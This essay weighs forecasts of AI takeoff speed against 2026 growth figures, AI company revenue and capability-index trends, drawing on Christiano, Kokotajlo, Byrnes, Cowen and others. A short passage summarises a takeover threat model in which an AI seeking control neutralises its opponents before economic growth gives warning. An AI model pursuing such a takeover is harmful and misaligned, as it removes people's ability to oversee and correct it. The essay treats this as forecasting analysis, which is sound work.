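The researchers concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". They rated all three direct measures of growth as neutral: output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. They also rated interest rates, which are informative because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless real rates are higher. Rates were elevated in June, but within their historical range.

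The two strong ratings don't show that anything changed after 2023. Both shares were already rising before 2019 and kept rising, and because the method holds the trend flat from 2010, an indicator that continues an old climb will eventually score as strong evidence. The researchers do this deliberately because they regard the persistence of such trends as relevant to a takeoff, and perhaps it is. Even if nothing unusual were happening, one in five indicators should still be rated mild or strong, which is two or three out of twelve. The tracker had five, but several of the indicators tend to move together, which makes a count that high more likely by chance.

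### Two paths from the same present

Here are two ways in which world output might grow from 2027, in percent a year:

| Year | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 3 |
| 2028 | 6 | 3 |
| 2029 | 10 | 3 |
| 2030 | 16 | 4 |
| 2031 | 22 | 8 |
| 2032 | 30 | 30 |
| 2033 | 100 | 100 |

On both paths, output first doubles within a year in 2033. On path A, output grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.16 × 1.22 × 1.30 = 2.02 over the previous four years. This is a complete four-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, output grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.04 × 1.08 × 1.30 = 1.50 over the same years. This is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

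Both paths fit everything statisticians had measured by the end of 2026. In 2027 they differ by one percentage point, and growth often varies by more than that between ordinary years. By 2029 the paths are clearly different, but the label still depends on what comes next. If path B had an extra year of 50 percent growth between the year of 30 percent growth and the one-year doubling, the four years before that doubling would multiply output by 1.04 × 1.08 × 1.30 × 1.50 = 2.19. The takeoff would then be slow, although the first six years were the same. On a third path, growth stays between 3 and 5 percent for decades, neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling happens, and there is no takeoff in Christiano's sense.

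Current data can't show which of these paths the world is on, but they do rule out some combinations. With growth of 3.5 percent in 2025 and 3.1 percent in 2026, output would have to grow by an average of 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years. If the IMF is also right about 2027, doubling over the four years from 2027 to 2030 would require average growth of about 25 percent a year from 2028 to 2030. So if output starts doubling yearly at the beginning of 2029, the takeoff will be fast unless growth is about to rise more than tenfold. The growth figures for 2026 are almost no evidence of whether the takeoff would be fast or slow if yearly doubling began in 2045.

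### The case against measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts check and later the leader of the AI Futures Project, has drawn this conclusion about his own forecasts. A post about o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, quoted someone who had cited Christiano's definition and said the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo replied that takeoff would be fast by this definition, and that recent progress made him more confident of it. He expects world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. For a slow takeoff, weaker systems would first have to spread through the economy widely enough, and for long enough, to double output, and there isn't time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

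Rapid improvement in AI can make a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense less likely, even though people often cite it as a sign that one has begun. It brings forward the one-year doubling, and unless it brings forward the widespread use of AI by at least as much, it leaves less time for a four-year doubling to occur first.

Kokotajlo also thinks that output is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI cause both growth and the point of no return, but through different abilities and after different delays. A business adopting a new system has to buy it, test it and retrain its staff, whereas an AI trying to take control only has to neutralise its opponents. Expecting the two to coincide means assuming that the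 abilities and delays happen to match, and he sees no good reason to think they do.

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they controlled ports and sea routes around Africa and Asia. On the estimates he used, world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone who waited for output to accelerate would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years after it had become very hard to reverse.

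One reader disputed the example by converting it to modern speeds. American output would double in fifteen years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. Kokotajlo's observer would not concede that growth might be changing until the end of the seven-year doubling. The reader seems to mean that anyone paying attention would have had a good deal of warning by then. Kokotajlo answered that he chose 1700 because it was when things first seemed to be taking off, and that the point of no return had already passed. They also disagreed about whether growth before 1700 was already high by the standards of the time, and the estimates are probably too rough to settle that.

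According to Kokotajlo, Christiano discussed the argument with him and still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought this because AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies can put a system to work, and the economy can speed up, in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo expects each new generation of AI to arrive before firms have made heavy use of the last one, and the disagreement about o3 is the same.

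The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on output until shortly before it transformed the economy, because at first it accounts for such a small part of the total. In an example from a reply to the post, AI can fully replace human labour and its output triples every year. If human output is 100, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI output was about 1, so the total had risen from 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make this a full doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would come when it went from 12.5 to 125. The takeoff would then be fast, because world output would have grown by only about an eighth in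 the four years before, apart from ordinary growth. AI output grows smoothly in both cases. At this stage, therefore, the growth rate of AI's economic contribution matters more than its size, and AI companies' revenue is a rough guide to that rate.

Output is even less useful as a warning if Yudkowsky is right that growth will stay ordinary until AI kills everyone, because output would then never double in a year while anyone was alive to measure it. In his 2021 discussions with Christiano, he accepted that a huge rise in output before then would be evidence for Christiano's view. Growth of about 3 percent in 2026 is not yet evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano would also predict it if the one-year doubling were still ten years off.

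I. J. Good's machines could design their successors without selling anything, so Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky understandably don't treat world output as a warning sign. But one step in Christiano's argument is explicitly about economic value. He claims that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is nearly as useful. World output is a fair test of that claim, except that the choice of basket of goods can distort the measurement, even if the result comes too late to help anyone prepare.

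### Slow takeoff as slow diffusion

Economists often use "slow takeoff" in a different sense, to mean that businesses and governments will take a long time to put AI to use. Cowen (2025) takes this view in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* and guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If US growth rose by that much from the roughly 2 percent he considers normal, the economy would double in 28 years instead of 35. After thirty years, the country would be about 16 percent richer than without the increase.

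Cowen says he is optimistic about AI itself, and his reasons have little to do with its limits. He argues that sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy, and that many of them, such as universities and government services, will be slow to use AI well. People also become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how quickly the regulator approves them. In work where the weakest contributor determines the quality of the result, a smarter AI adds little once humans are the weakest contributors. He also points out that electricity took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent through enormous changes in technology.

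These arguments are persuasive as long as AI has to work inside existing organisations. They are weaker if AI can eventually run a whole firm, because a new firm would not need the consent of internal bodies such as a faculty senate, although it would still need approval from regulators, such as those for drugs. The long record of 2 percent growth also comes from a period when people did all the thinking, so it is weak evidence of how fast output would grow if AI did some of it.

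The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas hold a view of growth similar to Cowen's but go further on capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and regard 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They advise people to think first about how large the economy would become. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year, which would already be remarkable. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

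They agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, adding more machines to a fixed number of workers yields less and less, because each worker can use only so many. If the machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. Moll and Imas argue that for this to happen soon, five conditions must all hold:

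- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI has automated.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. When AI makes some goods very cheap, people may buy somewhat more of them and spend the money they save on things that still need human labour or scarce land. The sectors that produce those things grow slowly, so they come to make up most of the economy and hold back its growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a model of such "weak links" by economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable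 some time after 2100. Economists and AI experts also predicted limited growth in a survey reported in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They expected American growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030.

Other models produce very different results. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports simulations in which world output grew by 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, even after the researchers added investor uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. At that rate, output doubles in about six years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached similar rates in the twentieth century, but by adopting technology that other countries had already developed. Epoch's result conflicts with the first of Moll and Imas's conditions,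 since 40 percent of tasks is far from the whole economy. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the remaining 60 percent of tasks would hold back growth, and no economy has yet automated enough to show which side is closer to right.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet Moll made in August 2026 on whether real American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. Moll and a partner staked 240,000 dollars against such growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked 60,000 dollars on it, which implies a 20 percent probability that it will happen. MacAskill's side would win if American output grew as world output does on either path A or path B, so the bet tests whether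 explosive growth comes by 2033, not whether the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense.

The growth figures for 2026 fit Cowen's slow takeoff very well. If his account holds for several decades, Christiano's slow takeoff never happens, because it needs growth nearly ten times the rate that Cowen considers normal. Slow diffusion can even make a takeoff fast by Christiano's definition. If businesses take decades to absorb AI while laboratories reach superintelligence in a few years, and the superintelligence can expand production without waiting for those businesses, world output will grow at about 3 percent a year until shortly before it doubles in a single year.

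## What AI revenue before AGI shows

A takeoff would show up late in world output, because AI's output can multiply for years while it is still too small a share of the total to affect it much. In an online discussion in 2023, Christiano proposed a measure that would give evidence sooner, the revenue of companies that sell general AI systems. He guessed it would be about $1 billion that year, and argued that even this small sum slightly favoured slow takeoff. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $131 billion a year. By Christiano's method, that roughly triples the odds of slow takeoff. But the method depends on what he assumed his opponents expected, and at least one of them denied expecting it.

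### How a billion dollars became evidence

Christiano wrote that most people in the debate expect growth to become explosive eventually, with AI able to double world output every year, but disagree about how much AI will change the economy before that. Supporters of the slow view expect revenue from general AI to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year beforehand, and the full automation of the economy then to look like a continuation of the same trend. Supporters of the fast view expect less revenue but had not said how much less, so Christiano gave them a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow forecast.

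He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over that range by order of magnitude, so a takeoff was as likely to begin when AI earned between $10 million and $100 million a year as when it earned between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The range contains six such tenfold steps, and revenue had passed two of them without a takeoff when it reached $1 billion. That outcome had a two-thirds chance under the fast view and was certain under the slow view, so it favors the slow view by 3 to 2.

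For annual revenue of R dollars, the factor is 6/(13 − log₁₀R), because 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion and the range spans six factors of ten. At $100 billion the logarithm is 11, so the factor is 6/2 = 3. A person multiplies their earlier odds of slow takeoff by this number. Someone who began with slow and fast takeoff equally likely would put slow takeoff at 60 percent once revenue reached $1 billion, and at 75 percent once it reached $100 billion. Someone who began at four to one in favour of fast takeoff would still put fast takeoff at 57 percent at $100 billion.

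Under this method, revenue can only favour slow takeoff. Christiano expected people to object to this asymmetry, but thought it was unavoidable. If one person says that a bus will come at exactly noon, and another says it will come at some random time between eleven and noon, every minute after eleven without a bus counts against the second person, and only the bus's arrival could count in their favour. Similarly, the case for a takeoff that begins while AI revenue is still small weakens slightly each time revenue grows and no takeoff comes.

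### The same sum in late 2026

Fast-growing companies usually report a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, because last year's total is out of date. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* gives Anthropic's run rate as $81 billion on 31 October. The figure comes from the company's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

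The two add up to $131 billion, whose base-10 logarithm is 11.12. Revenue has passed 4.12 of the six steps, so 1.88 remain for the fast view, and the factor is 6/1.88 = 3.2. Christiano also offered a more generous version, in which the range ends at $100 trillion. That range has seven steps, of which 2.88 remain, so the factor is 7/2.88 = 2.4.

| Annual revenue | Share of the range passed, up to $10 trillion | Factor for slow takeoff | Factor if the range ends at $100 trillion |
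|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 | 1.75 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 2.3 |
| $131 billion | 69% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 3.5 |

AI revenue is now about 130 times Christiano's guess for 2023, but the factor by which it multiplies the odds has risen only from 1.5 to 3.2. Anyone who accepted his argument at the time has already adjusted their odds for the first billion in revenue, and should now multiply them by a further 2.1.

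Disputes over accounting hardly affect this calculation, because it works with orders of magnitude. In September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, but in October the company told investors it was almost $50 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) explains that the higher figure came mainly from trying to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, and pays those partners about 16 percent of that revenue. Such sales made up half of its revenue last year. If they still do, subtracting the partners' cut lowers Anthropic's $81 billion to about $75 billion and gives a factor of 3.15. If OpenAI's revenue is instead counted Anthropic's way, the two companies together have about $151 billion and the factor is 3.3.

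A worse problem is that run rates extrapolate from a short period. The Business Times reports that Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage fees and a single month of subscriptions, so one unusually busy month can add billions to the headline number, which is also unaudited. Quarterly revenue is steadier. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in about $108 billion, which would make the factor just over 3.

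### Steven Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano in the same discussion that takeoff would probably be fast, by which he meant less than two years from the time when people widely understand how AGI works to the singularity. He thought that large language models were not an early form of AGI, and that nobody had built one yet. In his view, they were a different kind of software, so their revenue was not evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

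He compared Christiano's range to a misuse of physics. Conservation of energy does not give the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd to read the law as predicting a half-life anywhere from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then to count the measured value against it. A physicist who guesses the half-life relies on other things she believes, so a wrong guess is not evidence against conservation of energy.

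Byrnes also thought that the evidence was too easy to foresee. The translation industry takes in some $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. A small part of that industry would be enough to push AI revenue past $1 billion, so it would have been unreasonable to expect revenue to stay below that until AGI. Everybody would have accepted the slow takeoff prediction that AI would become a billion-dollar business, so the fact that it came true is almost no evidence for the very controversial prediction that AI will grow to the size of the world economy.

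Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about AI before AGI. If systems short of AGI transformed the world, that would be a slow takeoff, and AGI would no longer be the event to worry about. People who expect a fast takeoff must therefore believe that revenue from such systems will stay below some limit under roughly $10 trillion, and he asked Byrnes what that limit was. He asked whether $10 billion or $100 billion would be evidence against a fast takeoff. If the only doubt was about the range between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he wanted to know what principle allowed $1 trillion but ruled out $10 trillion.

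He did not accept that the market had been obvious either. He said it had been unclear beforehand whether a network that learns to imitate human text could handle customer support or write code well enough to help an engineer. He had himself been unsure where such systems would stop being useful, and each year of growing revenue made him more sceptical that there was a fundamental divide.

After thinking about the plateau, Byrnes expected language models to level off at about the point where they mainly help skilled people rather than replace them. He thought they could recombine the concepts in their training data very well, but couldn't keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going astray. He expected a later kind of system to manage this, perhaps within a couple of years of people learning how to build it. He said he could easily be wrong, and he did not give a dollar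 figure.

### What survives of the argument

Byrnes is right that a theory may not predict a given quantity, but a person who holds the theory also has beliefs about the market for AI, and evidence bears on all of these beliefs together. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave fast takeoff 60 percent and slow takeoff 40, and that in a third of their fast scenarios AI earned less than $100 billion a year before AGI. Actual revenue has ruled out those scenarios, which leaves 40 points on each side, so slow takeoff rises from 40 to 50 percent. If none of their fast scenarios had revenue that low, their probabilities stay the same. How much revenue should change a person's view depends on what they expected beforehand, and Christiano's factor of 3.2 is correct only for someone whose expectations were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude.

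Perhaps nobody had such expectations. Yudkowsky thought growth would stay near 5 percent, about two points above normal, until an AI killed everyone. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so two extra points of growth would add more than $2 trillion in a year. AI could account for all of that and earn many times its current revenue without contradicting him.

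AI revenue so far is an even weaker test of Kokotajlo's reason for expecting a fast takeoff. He thinks superintelligence will come too soon for weaker systems to spread through the economy, and Christiano considered this the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without making a forecast about existing AI. If revenue tripled every year and explosive growth began at the end of 2028, AI would be earning about $1.2 trillion at that point, which is well within the fast range. A person with this view might have put all their probability on the top two steps, from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Revenue of $131 billion is 6 percent of the way through those steps on a log scale, so the factor is 1.06, which is practically no evidence.

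Anyone who expected a small project to produce AGI while AI was still a minor business does have to change their mind. AI revenue now rules out the basement-project end of Christiano's range, at least for this generation of AI companies. Byrnes's appeal to translation also explains less than it did, because Anthropic alone now takes in more than the whole translation industry did on his figure, and much of its revenue comes from tools that write software. He could reply that the information technology industry is worth over $1 trillion a year and leaves plenty of room, but that would concede that the obvious ceiling is much higher than the one he mentioned.

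Revenue is also direct evidence on the second step of Christiano's original case for slow takeoff, the claim that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is nearly as useful. Customers paid $27 billion in one quarter for systems that make plenty of mistakes, so they evidently find work that AI can do profitably even when its output needs checking. If AI companies had found no customers until their models were almost perfect, Christiano's claim would have looked false. The revenue removes one reason to think that imperfect AI could not be worth much, but it doesn't prove that the last systems before superintelligence will be nearly as useful as superintelligence.

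This evidence fits both a slow takeoff and no takeoff. If Cowen's guess of half a percentage point of extra growth a year applied to the whole world, AI would add about $590 billion to output in the first year and several trillion within a decade. Revenue of $131 billion is what he should expect, but it also fits a technology that levels off at the size of the internet.

Christiano separately supported that comparison by arguing that rapid growth in revenue and investment, together with the automation of real mental work, is almost bound to happen if deep learning is going to transform the world. He put the chance of seeing all this if it isn't at 25 percent at most, and he raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to such a transformation from 25 to 50 percent. Byrnes objected that pocket calculators had automated mental work too. The 25 percent is a guess about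 how often technologies grow like this and then stop, and someone thinking of railways or the early web may well guess higher.

### The distance to $10 trillion

Revenue of $131 billion is 0.11 percent of world output. The companies' own share of output is smaller, because output counts only the value that each firm adds to what it buys, and AI companies buy a great deal of computing. Ten trillion dollars would be 76 times current revenue and 8.5 percent of last year's output. To reach that by the end of 2030, revenue would have to nearly triple in each of four years (a factor of 76^(1/4), or 2.95).

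It has grown faster than that before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. These are the dates at which present revenue would reach $10 trillion at various rates:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | $10 trillion reached |
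|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Anthropic's run rate, July to October 2026, annualised | Late 2031 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's forecast for its own revenue in 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 4.7-fold | The leading companies in 2025 | Autumn 2029 |
| 8-fold | The leading companies in early 2026, annualised | Around the end of 2028 |

The top two rows are the most recent and also the slowest. Todd noticed in early 2026 that the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the average growth rate rose. He asked whether Anthropic would keep up its pace once it had most of the revenue, or slow towards OpenAI's rate once there was less market share left to take.

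By the autumn, Anthropic had about 60 percent of the two companies' combined revenue, but its growth had slowed. Its sales rose by more than 140 percent from the first quarter to the second, and by about 47 percent from the second to the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company returned to an operating loss. Its run rate grew from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Most of that increase came in October, so the slowdown may have been brief, as Mowshowitz (2026) expected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

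By contrast, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter but then stopped growing for two months, after a new model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. November revenue was almost 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. OpenAI still expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The higher of the two recent rates is therefore a forecast by a company that just missed its last one, and that rate would have to continue for three more years.

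If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach about $30 trillion at the end of 2031 and $90 trillion a year later, three quarters of present world output. Customers can't keep spending a growing share of the world's income, so either revenue growth will slow sharply before then or world output will begin to grow explosively. On the slow view, output will grow explosively, and this will look like a continuation of the existing trend to anyone who has been watching AI revenue.

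### What the companies have promised to spend

Investors and suppliers are betting that growth will continue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Together, these commitments are more than twelve times the two companies' annual revenue.

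These commitments are reckless if AI stops growing, but meeting them wouldn't require anything like a takeoff. Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than its present run rate, and much of the rest extends to 2045. OpenAI's commitments average about $190 billion a year over four years, nearly four times its current revenue. The two companies therefore need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, which a technology on the scale of the internet could provide.

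The price of Anthropic's shares suggests that investors have similar expectations. The company sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. A company with a tenth of a $10 trillion market would take in $1 trillion a year, so investors who confidently expected this by 2030 should have been willing to pay several times as much. Investors may be wrong, and *Takeoff speeds* gives no reason to think that they would foresee a takeoff. They have also been nervous about AI in both directions. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly.

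Capital spending adds little evidence beyond revenue, because it largely follows from revenue. Companies build data centres because revenue has grown, and revenue grows partly because the new data centres let them serve more customers.

Knowing how heavily customers rely on what they buy would be more informative. According to the prospectus, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. That is wide adoption, but the threshold is low, since a corporation with tens of thousands of employees can spend $100,000 on a trial in one department. If 250 of these firms paid exactly that amount each, they would contribute $25 million, or 0.03 percent of Anthropic's run rate.

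Most of the executives in the survey by Bloom and his co-authors also hadn't noticed much change in their own firms. A firm may keep paying for AI tools because they save its staff some time, because it expects larger savings later, or because it doesn't want to fall behind. Its payment measures something AI is already doing only in the first case. If many firms are buying for the other two reasons, a few disappointing years would reduce AI revenue.

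### Revenue and value

Payments within the AI industry can make revenue look better than it is. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and buy its models. In November Google and Microsoft also agreed to join Nvidia and four other suppliers in buying $26 billion of new shares. These deals worry investors, but they inflate Anthropic's revenue less than people often suppose. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Google's computers, Google's sales go up. Anthropic's revenue rises only if a backer buys more of its models than it otherwise would.

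Low prices can also inflate demand. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of the excess paid for research on future models, but customers would surely buy less if they had to cover all of the company's costs. This doesn't apply to Anthropic, whose revenue of $17 billion nearly covered its costs in the same quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of its notes, a form of debt that converts into shares.

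Other omissions make the revenue figure too low. The $131 billion excludes Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Christiano warned that revenue also depends heavily on whether transactions happen between firms or inside them. For example, Google records no AI sale when it uses its own Gemini models to improve its search engine, but an independent search company would have to pay for the same service.

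Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, so more than a billion people use it free. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, which covers a little of the value of this free use. If each free user would have been willing to pay $5 a month, the benefit to them is worth about $65 billion a year, about half of the two companies' revenue. Adding all of this would raise Christiano's factor only from 3.2 to 3.5.

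The gap between price and value may be much wider for businesses. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools can do for 30 cents a programming task that would take a person an hour and cost $30. That ratio of 100 to 1 can't hold for all AI revenue, because people buy many 30-cent tasks that they would never have paid $30 for. If it did hold, AI would already be doing $13 trillion of work a year, which is past the top of Christiano's original range, and savings equal to a tenth of world output would be unmistakable in the productivity figures. A ratio of 10 to 1 is harder to rule out. It would put the value of AI's work at $1.3 trillion a year and the factor in favour of slow takeoff at nearly 7. So uncertainty about what the work is worth matters far more to the argument than the missing $20 billion in OpenAI's accounts.

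Falling prices widen this gap over time. Lower prices on new models and discounts for some customers cut about $600 million from Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, and both companies face cheaper competitors whose models anyone can download. If competition pushes the price of AI work down towards the cost of the electricity and chips behind it, revenue could level off while the amount of work AI does keeps rising. For related reasons, Christiano thought the industry's costs might be a better measure than its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined operating costs of about $38 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $154 billion, which makes his factor 3.3.

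## Have capabilities risen without jumps?

AI capabilities have risen since 2023 without a jump as large as those in some earlier technologies. On the broadest public measure, the largest step came in September 2024, when one release brought nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress then stayed faster than it had been before the release. This supports the claim that capability rises continuously. However, researchers designed most of the measures after seeing how AI was improving, and at least one effect on the world in 2026 was far more abrupt than the rise in scores.

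### How large a jump has to be

A common way to measure a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search for abrupt progress in the history of technology. The researchers take the gain since the last data point, work out how long it would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtract the time that actually passed:

discontinuity = gain ÷ earlier rate per year − years elapsed

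In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it brings ten to a hundred years of progress at once, and large if it brings a hundred or more. A discontinuity is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

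Nuclear weapons were a jump in this sense, equal to roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Book production in Western Europe changed slope, doubling every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. Telecommunications rose steeply but smoothly, with no jump worth ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015. Jumps and changes of slope are easy to confuse when faster growth begins with a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats faster growth as a new trend only after two fast steps in a row.

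### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can track AI progress over several years. Models soon get nearly everything right on easy tests, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on the tests that are still hard in 2026. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the number of tests as nearly 40, and it has since passed 50. Because some models have taken both easier and harder tests, Epoch can estimate how much harder one test is than another and then place all the models on one scale.

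Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built in a similar way. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Epoch fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15 percent better than one at 130, but the number of points the best score gains in a year is still meaningful.

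| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast. Because the data are sparse, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. The first rate is higher than the 3.3 in the table because it includes 2022, when scores rose quickly.

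### The step of September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. The record had risen 4.2 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini raised it by another 6.6 points. At 3.3 points a year, that is two years of progress, and subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a discontinuity of 1.8 years.

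The result depends on what counts as the earlier trend:

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Discontinuity in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.8 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 1.1 years |
| Epoch's line for models without reasoning, to early 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years |
| Epoch's line up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years |

All of these are far below ten years. OpenAI also spread the advance over two releases, and the full o1 model reached 142.7 in December. If we count everything from June to December 2024 as one step, it equals 3.3 years of progress on the slowest of these trends.

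GPT-4's score is the weakest part of the calculation, because Epoch AI gives it a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was 121, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year and the discontinuity was only 0.7 years. If it was 129, the record had hardly risen in fifteen months and the discontinuity was about eight years, which is still below the threshold. Epoch also refits all the scores whenever it adds models and tests. In the November 2026 edition, which the visualisation project Globaia has charted, GPT-4's score is 122. The earlier rate is then about 6.3 points a year and, if o1-mini's score has not changed, the discontinuity is about ten months.

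For comparison, the largest jump in computer chess noted in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* came in 2007 and equaled just over five years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, equaled less than ten years of progress on an image recognition test.

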